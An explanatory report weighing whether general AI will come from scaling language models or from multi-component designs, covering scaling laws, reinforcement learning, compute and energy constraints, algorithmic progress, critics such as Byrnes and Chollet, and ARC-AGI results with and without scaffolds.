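# Will scaled language models or multi-component architectures produce the first general AI?

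## What are the two paths, and how would we tell which got there first?

General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can, including long projects without human help. Researchers disagree about how developers will first build it. Some expect it to come from language models, the large neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, as companies train them with more computing power, data and practice at hard tasks. Others think those models lack something that extra training won't supply. They expect general AI to need distinct parts for memory, planning or modelling the physical world, or a different way of learning. The answer affects when general AI might arrive and how much warning people would have before it could do serious harm.

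### Language models, training and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a language model, software splits text into tokens (short words or pieces of words), and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

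Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The training program takes a passage of existing text and compares the network's probabilities with the token that comes next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token, which is 0.69 if *p* was 50% and 0.11 if *p* was 90%. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network picks up grammar and geography without anyone entering them, because they help it predict the next token. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, thinks next-word prediction differs from other narrow training tasks because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world.

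Pretraining teaches a network to continue text, so developers train it further to carry out tasks. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader scores each one. The training program then makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more probable. Nobody has to demonstrate the solution, as long as someone can check it. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend).

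Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP for a network with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of text, so a network with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scaling means increasing compute, data and model size while keeping the basic method the same. Its advocates rely on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how the prediction penalty falls as those quantities grow.

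### Why the definition changes the answer

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychological testing, levels of capability and efficiency of learning, and the result under economic definitions was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions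 and did the scoring, but the results varied enough that another scorer would probably find a similar spread.

The definition of general AI can also favour one path over the other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers commonly work around this by feeding the model very long texts or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as "capability contortions" that mask the weakness. A model might use excellent notes to finish a month-long project and, on their view, still only appear to have memory. Anyone who accepts this has partly accepted that general AI needs a new component, or at least continual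 learning, meaning lasting knowledge and skill gained during use.

Other proposals measure learning instead of achievement. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, so it drops the comparison with humans and proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

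Defining general AI by the work it can finish is useful here because it leaves open how the system is built. Memory in a text file counts as much as memory in the network's parameters, as long as the system finishes the project. The definition is still hard to meet. The results AGI Society collected for Astra include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Those results are remarkable, but they don't seem to cover "nearly all" of a skilled person's work.

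### Prosaic AGI

The best-known early statement of the scaling side's premise dates from November 2016, before large language models. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, described what he called prosaic AGI, a system that can replicate human behaviour but involves no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Developers would build it from existing techniques, with more computing power and much adjustment. He expected them to train it mostly by reinforcement learning and did not mention predicting text.

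Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%, for two main reasons. He knew of no convincing argument against the possibility, and over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that require understanding "how to think". He also thought that someone forced in 1990 to write down a concrete way that AGI might work could easily have given the same cluster of methods a 10 to 20% chance, and those methods had only gained ground since.

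The figure was a lower bound, which was enough for his purpose of showing that researchers should already be working out how to make such a system safe. It is weak as a forecast, because a lack of good objections is not much of a reason to expect success, and the record he appealed to came mostly from narrower tasks. He also argued that if powerful AI comes soon, it is much more likely to be prosaic. The obvious reason is that there would be less time for anyone to find and develop a new idea.

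### What "a new architecture" can mean

People who doubt that scaling will be enough have at least three different things in mind.

The mildest proposal keeps the language model at the centre and adds a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, stored memory and a loop in which to act. *Language model cognitive architecture*, an entry on the forum LessWrong that the researcher Seth Herd last edited in 2024, describes the model as a "cognitive engine" to which designers add components to make the system goal-directed and fill gaps in the model's abilities.

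A more radical proposal gives the language model a minor role or none. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants a system built around a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Other modules would use its predictions to plan.

The remaining proposal is about how a system learns. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, expects AGI to use learning and planning algorithms like those of the human brain, which he calls "brain-like AGI".

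A new learning algorithm and a scaffold differ from a language model in separate ways. The algorithm that Byrnes has in mind would be a new idea, but it might turn out to be simple enough for a small team to write in a modest amount of code and then run at scale. A scaffold has many parts but may contain no new idea, in which case general AI built that way would be prosaic in Christiano's sense. Evidence that general AI needs multiple components is therefore not evidence that it needs a scientific breakthrough, or vice versa.

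### A spectrum, and a coding agent somewhere on it

Today's coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have features of both paths. When a user asks the agent to fix a program, the scaffold sends the language model the request and a list of tools. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished. The model may also write notes to a file and read them back hours later. One network does all the reasoning, as the scaling side would expect, but engineers also designed a memory, a set of tools and a controller outside the network.

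Designers can add a little or a lot to a model, and the more they add, the more of the problem-solving method comes from them. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) added only a complete log of past events to a coding agent, with about thirty lines of instructions. They compared it with heavier designs, including one in which a chief agent delegates to four specialists sharing a database, and another with some 600 lines of instructions telling the model to write and update a simulator of its surroundings.

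The boundary between a model and the software around it can also shift during training. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard for AI agents, note that Anthropic can run reinforcement learning on Claude inside the Claude Code scaffold. They could not establish how much this helps. If a model is trained this way, it learns behaviour that suits the scaffold, and the two can no longer be cleanly separated.

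### Two tests for a winning system

If a general AI turns out to be a language model inside a designed structure, two experiments would help to assign the credit. One is to remove the structure and measure how much ability disappears. The other is to put an older language model inside the same structure and measure how far it falls short. If the older model does nearly as well, the design was the advance, but if it fails badly, the newer network was.

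Rough versions of both experiments already exist for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from ARC Prize. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115%, where *h* is the number of actions in a human baseline and *a* is the number the AI takes, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%.

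ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for Astra in two scaffolds. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that Anthropic model's score in the standard scaffold. NVIDIA then ran Opus 5 inside AVO, an agent system with persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in an open-source scaffold based on the log of Fox and colleagues.

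| Language model | Structure around it | Games | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Official | 7.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Keeps reasoning, condenses history | Public | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Official | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps reasoning, condenses history | Official | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
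| Claude Opus 4.6 | Full log and code tools | Public | 42.4% | Fox and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Official | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full log and code tools | Public | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| Claude Opus 5 | AVO | Public | 100% | NVIDIA |

Astra scores 37 points lower without the structure, but two facts reduce how much of that drop can be credited to design. First, the scoring rule penalizes extra moves heavily, so a player who finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. Second, the structure is thin. It contains no planner or world model, and OpenAI explains that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard scaffold removes reasoning that the network learned to rely on. Fox and colleagues ran a cleaner test by removing the log from agents that kept their coding tools and could still write their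 own notes. Scores fell by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model.

How much a scaffold matters varies a lot from task to task. Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did, though most of their scaffolds were built for a single benchmark. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models with three general-purpose scaffolds and found that changing the scaffold changed success rates by no more than 8 points, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

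Switching to an older model lowers the score more. With the standard scaffold held fixed, moving from Sol to Astra adds 55 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly treats this as the like-for-like comparison, rather than the 7.8% versus 99.9% that circulated at Astra's launch. The two Claude models suggest the same thing. Opus 4.6 reached 42.4% with a full log and code tools, and Opus 5 nearly completed the benchmark with a very similar scaffold. The runs may have differed in how many actions they allowed, and NVIDIA warns that its own result is not a controlled measurement of what AVO contributes. Still, good structure raised a strong model's score from under a third of the marks to nearly all of them, and helped a model one generation older much less.

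So on these games each ingredient helped most when the other was present, and if a general AI showed the same pattern, both camps would claim victory. The fairest way to decide between them would probably be to look at how much the designers had to build in. If a generic loop with a notebook is enough, and older models fail inside it, most of the credit belongs to scaling. The structure would deserve the credit if it made a model that had been on sale for two years general. For a system that hardly uses a language model, researchers could apply the same reasoning by replacing its new learning algorithm with a standard one, keeping the compute equal, and checking what the system can still do.

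The second test also bears on the speed of "takeoff", researchers' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They use "overhang" for resources already in place, such as chips or strong models, that a new method could exploit at once. Opus 5 is a small example of an overhang. New software raised its score from 30.2% to 100% without retraining its network. A new learning algorithm might be able to exploit a much larger overhang in the data centres that companies have built to train and run language models.

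## Why might scaling language models be enough?

The case for scaling rests on scaling laws, which let researchers estimate, before training a larger language model, how well it will predict text. Better prediction leads towards general AI only if it produces new abilities, and only as long as companies can keep increasing compute, data and model size.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Researchers call the average prediction penalty the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an early OpenAI study, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, so each doubling of one quantity cut the loss by a fixed percentage, as long as the other two were plentiful. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

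The shape of the network hardly mattered. With the number of parameters fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. But the comparison covered only different shapes of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, so it couldn't show how a very different kind of system would do.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger networks. For ten times the compute, they recommended a network 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

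The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier work's use of the same schedule for shrinking parameter updates whatever the length of the run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. To test their own rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, scoring more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

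### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, and *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what a person writes next is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the third is that from training on a finite amount of text. *A* and *B* set the size of those terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

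| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| *A*/*N*ᵅ | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| *B*/*D*ᵝ | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Using a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, about 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10²³, halves the avoidable part of the loss from 0.25 to 0.12. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives the correct next token rises from 14% to 16%, while a perfect predictor would reach 18%.

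The constants are less precise than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the errors worse. Their constants give losses of 1.97 and 1.89 for the same two models, with a floor of 1.82. The refit strengthened the practical advice, because it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the advice after testing how sensitive it was to changes in the analysis.

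### From prediction error to ability

The formula predicts a model's average loss on text like its training text. It has no term for arithmetic, planning or any other skill. A decisive step in a proof counts no more towards the average than the word "the", so a small fall in loss could come with a large change in what a model can do or with almost no change.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might progress from general AI to superintelligence, treats this as the main uncertainty about scaling. It notes that some abilities may seem to appear suddenly only because of how researchers score tests. Suppose a task takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that improves from 80% to 90% reliability on each step goes from solving 11% of such tasks to 35%. The underlying improvement is gradual, but someone who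 needs the finished answer would still notice a jump.

Ability can sometimes follow a regular curve of its own. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave simple problems of adjustable length to five models from one family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In the addition task, accuracy fell exponentially as the list of numbers grew, but the decline was more gradual in larger models. Its characteristic length rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, a 14-fold increase for 47 times as many parameters. Larger models didn't need noticeably fewer tokens to reach a correct answer. Returns diminished with size, but there was no plateau over that range. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and the experiment varied only their size, so it provides little evidence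 about what more reinforcement learning would add.

One theoretical reason to expect prediction to provide much of general intelligence comes from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favours simple ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Genewein and colleagues cite work suggesting that most of AIXI's difficulty lies in the predictor, and they describe pretraining on internet text as a rough, resource-limited approximation of that part. The same theory suggests adding explicit planning, so it supports a language model combined with other components better than it supports prediction alone. They call the argument incomplete, and I don't think it is strong evidence, because AIXI assumes unlimited computation and we can learn little from it about what a limited amount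 can achieve.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Developers can also use compute to improve a model's abilities through reinforcement learning, especially on tasks that software can check. Genewein and colleagues report that the stages after pretraining have started to use as much compute as pretraining, and even more.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how this kind of training scales. They trained models on maths problems and tracked the pass rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. It followed an S-curve:

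*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)ˢ)

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *R*max is the ceiling, and *C* is the compute spent so far. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and correctly predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

Their best method had a ceiling of 61%, but that ceiling was specific to one model and training method. Using more precise numbers in the network's final layer had raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model had a higher ceiling too. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) says that the training data and the quality of the checker can also move the ceiling, and it treats the published equations as aids to interpretation rather than a universal law. A curve that flattens may therefore mean only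 that the developers need a better training recipe or a bigger model.

Reinforcement learning can also scale predictably without language. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and rated them with a version of Elo, the rating system used in chess. In one game, Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points, and the trend helped predict the results of runs up to a hundred times larger. The average game score was much less predictable, and Zheng and colleagues argue that some environments will have no such scaling law. A bigger limitation for general AI is that all these experiments were scored automatically, whereas much skilled work, such as deciding which research project is worth a year of effort, cannot be graded quickly and reliably.

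### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more compute when answering a question, by writing a longer chain of reasoning first. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved steadily with both more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates from OpenAI's charts that a hundred times more reasoning typically raised a model's score on competition maths from 20% to 80%, while the same gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times more training compute.

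In November 2025, Ord argued that the rapid gains until then had been affordable because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training costs. Once it costs as much as pretraining, increasing it another tenfold makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. He estimated that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT generations would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Most further progress would then have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

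*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, accepts much of this but disputes the 10,000 figure, because OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the original chart, there were few data points, and one method that Khatri and colleagues tested had more than twice the slope of another. Epoch also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark, but by December a newer model needed only about 5 million.

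Ord expected perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains ran out. A year later, GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by an average of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The general slowdown his slopes seemed to imply hasn't arrived, though the slopes could still be right, because better algorithms and longer reasoning may have compensated.

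### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known general argument for relying on computation in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019. Sutton argued that researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which often helps in the short term. In the long run, general methods that can use more computation do better, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge can even make a program too complicated to benefit from extra computation.

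Chess is one of his examples. Many researchers had hoped to capture how strong players understand the game, but the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Go followed about twenty years later. Because the game has so many possible positions, programmers had tried to use human knowledge to avoid search, until DeepMind's systems combined search with what neural networks had learned from self-play.

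Genewein and colleagues caution that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, even with more compute. Programs improved because people found better ways to narrow the search, and in Go, neural networks learned to do much of that narrowing. This history supports general methods that learn from large amounts of computation, but it leaves open whether today's language models are the right methods.

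Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton within days in an essay called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and their training data. People had built image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in a picture, rather than letting the networks learn to do so. They chose the networks' structure and assembled training sets far larger than a child needs. Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Companies have so far made up the difference by spending more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by about 1.5 times a year, while investment in AI hardware has grown by about 2.5 times.

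Sutton doubts that language models are the best example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent system should learn from the consequences of its own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models. On this view, human text is one more form of built-in human knowledge. Reinforcement learning partly meets this objection, because a model trained on whether its programs work is learning from consequences. But the model usually stops learning when training ends, and Sutton wants systems to keep learning for as long as they run.

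### Text, chips, electricity and money

Genewein and colleagues write that the central question about getting from general AI to superintelligence by scaling may be whether scaling "can be sustained long enough". The same question applies to reaching general AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, the largest models of 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

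Text is the most obvious shortage. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an earlier Epoch study, judged that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of that size would need about 40 trillion parameters and 800 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times as much text as Chinchilla used. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. The Chinchilla formula, with its published constants, also gives a loss of 1.73 for such a model, close to the floor of 1.69. This extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula, but it suggests that pretraining on ordinary text may have only modest room left to reduce loss.

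Developers can use compute to generate more training data. Training repeatedly on a model's raw output can degrade later models, but developers can also let a model work on a problem for a long time and train its successor on the best answers. Simulations and reinforcement learning also produce new data. Genewein and colleagues therefore think a shortage of data could slow progress without stopping it. This seems most plausible in mathematics and programming, where software can identify and discard bad answers.

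Physical inputs are growing quickly, but at different rates. The figures below come from Epoch's pages on training compute and cost, chip sales and energy use.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3× |
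| Energy efficiency of AI hardware | 1.4× |

Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. At these rates, the share of new computing power needed for the largest training runs would about double each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates that the leading developers use less than half of the total, so they still have some room to grow. Electricity may be a tighter limit. In its earlier study, Epoch expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. The largest data centres now approach a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million US homes.

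Money could run short as well. OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. If spending kept tripling every year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2030. OpenAI could pay that only if AI had become enormously profitable or investors were sure it would.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that growth in compute, data, power and investment can probably continue until 2030. It says the most likely reasons for a slowdown include investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress comparable to the roughly six years of scaling after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. The two forecasts mostly cover different periods, and together they suggest that scaling language models has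 its best chance of producing general AI in the next few years.

### How much comes from better algorithms

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations, so researchers combine algorithmic efficiency and compute into a measure called "effective compute". Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of that growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 2 to 6 times a year, which would put the share between a third and nearly 60% with the other two factors unchanged.

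Estimates of algorithmic progress vary partly because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that fall between about 3 and 4 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models that had reached the same capability and got a median of about 10 times a year, with results from 2 to 400, but describes the method as unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones between 2023 and 2025, and found 16 to 60 times a year. One reader objected on LessWrong that this result depended on a few inefficiently trained models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Matching an inefficient model is easier than improving on an efficient one, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to progress at the frontier.

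The source of the gains matters more for the choice between the two paths. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. It attributes most of the rest to using Chinchilla's scaling rule instead of Kaplan's. Genewein and colleagues instead credit many small improvements. If a few large changes did produce most of the gains, Brooks was right that human design matters, and another change of architecture could be worth years of extra spending.

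The transformer's advantage also depended on scale. The same study estimates total efficiency gains of about 3,360 times at high compute, but perhaps only 20 times for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. A researcher with a small budget could have badly underestimated the transformer, and could make the same mistake about its successor. Small runs can also lead researchers to overestimate a method. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement learning methods that looked better in small runs fell behind in large ones. Showing that a new design beats the language model may therefore take a great deal of compute.

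Language models may already be helping to find better algorithms. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes many credible claims that AI has begun to accelerate algorithmic progress, but finds it hard to tell by how much. A large acceleration could keep effective compute growing after growth in the supply of chips and electricity slows. It could also help researchers find an architecture that replaces the language model.

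## What do critics say language models cannot learn, and how have those claims fared?

Scaling has made language models better at most things researchers measure, but critics argue that no amount of scaling will produce certain abilities. They most often cite learning during use, learning from few examples, solving unfamiliar problems, understanding the physical world and running long projects alone.

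### Does imitating people set a ceiling?

Steven Byrnes makes the most general version of the argument. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicted that language models would never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, even with better scaffolds and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. In early 2026, he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that pretraining teaches a model to output what a person would probably have written next, so most of its competence comes from copying people who were already competent. Byrnes thinks people get their own competence from reinforcement learning and planning, which can work in situations nobody has faced before.

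The pretraining penalty, −log *p*, is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. If only 5% of those who write about a hard problem solve it, a perfect predictor will produce a correct solution about 5% of the time. A model can do better than the typical writer by always giving the most common answer. When 40% of people agree on the right answer and the rest make scattered mistakes, that strategy is always right, but it can't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

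Reinforcement learning offers a way past this limit, because the grader rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone has written it before. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt. Over 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and training then makes the steps that led to the proof more likely. If its chance were one in a billion, it would almost certainly learn nothing from 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start with problems that the model already has a realistic chance of solving through imitation, though success on these may bring harder ones within reach.

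Byrnes regards this later training as a caveat to a picture in which language models get most of their abilities from imitation. In the Shapira interview, he revised one part of his position. He used to say that language models would plateau, but he now thinks that was never the right word, because it implies that they stop improving at everything. Chess programs, for example, keep getting better at chess. He now claims that language models will never match a human brain in some abilities. He also admitted that, if forced to guess earlier, he would have underestimated what they can do now.

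The new wording is more accurate but harder to refute, since no amount of progress on other abilities would contradict it. Its value depends on which abilities he names. The main one is building new concepts on other new concepts when none of them were in the training data.

### Unfamiliar puzzles: the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, has long argued that language models mostly retrieve and recombine patterns from their training data. If so, they should fail on problems that require a pattern they haven't seen. His tests use puzzles that require little knowledge, so that a model can't succeed by having read more than a person.

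Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with the games described earlier, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

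The scores below for the first version come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, and the newest scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0%: GPT-3, 2020 | 87.5%: OpenAI's o3, 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24%: best contest entry, 2025 | 91.25%: best contest entry, 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), standard scaffold | Under 1%: leading models at launch | 81.2%: Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 |
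| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept between moves | 38.3%: GPT-5.6 Sol on public games, July 2026 | 100%: GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 |

On the first version of ARC-AGI, most of the progress came from the model itself. Scaling alone had achieved little by 2024, when GPT-4o scored 5%. Scores jumped with o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length, which ARC Prize said could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models had never shown. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so the format was familiar, and the run that scored 87.5% used 172 times as much compute as one that scored 75.7%.

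It is harder to tell what produced the high scores on ARC-AGI-2. The contest requires entries to run offline on modest hardware, which rewards clever engineering. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents write and test small programs that might reproduce the hidden rule, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, including compressing a 176-billion-parameter open model to fit on four small chips. Outside the contest, large commercial models had almost saturated the test by the spring of 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

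Most of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from better models. In the standard scaffold, OpenAI's best score rose from 0.43% with GPT-5.5 in the spring to 70.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra in December, and preserving the model's reasoning added the remaining 30 points. Chollet told The Decoder that general-purpose settings like this are fair if all users can access them and developers report them clearly.

A more elaborate scaffold achieved almost as much with older models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had each model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the standard scaffold. The figure is somewhat inflated, because the team used a higher reasoning setting to replay any game that scored below 80 and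 kept the better result. The scaffold's designers could also study the public games. The gain is still too large to dismiss, and it shows that a well-designed scaffold can improve an existing model's performance far more than a notebook does.

The advantage of that design didn't last long. In September, ARC Prize observed that Astra, a new model, was turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track them. Zeng's team had built a similar method into their scaffold in July, but Astra did this in a scaffold with no such instructions.

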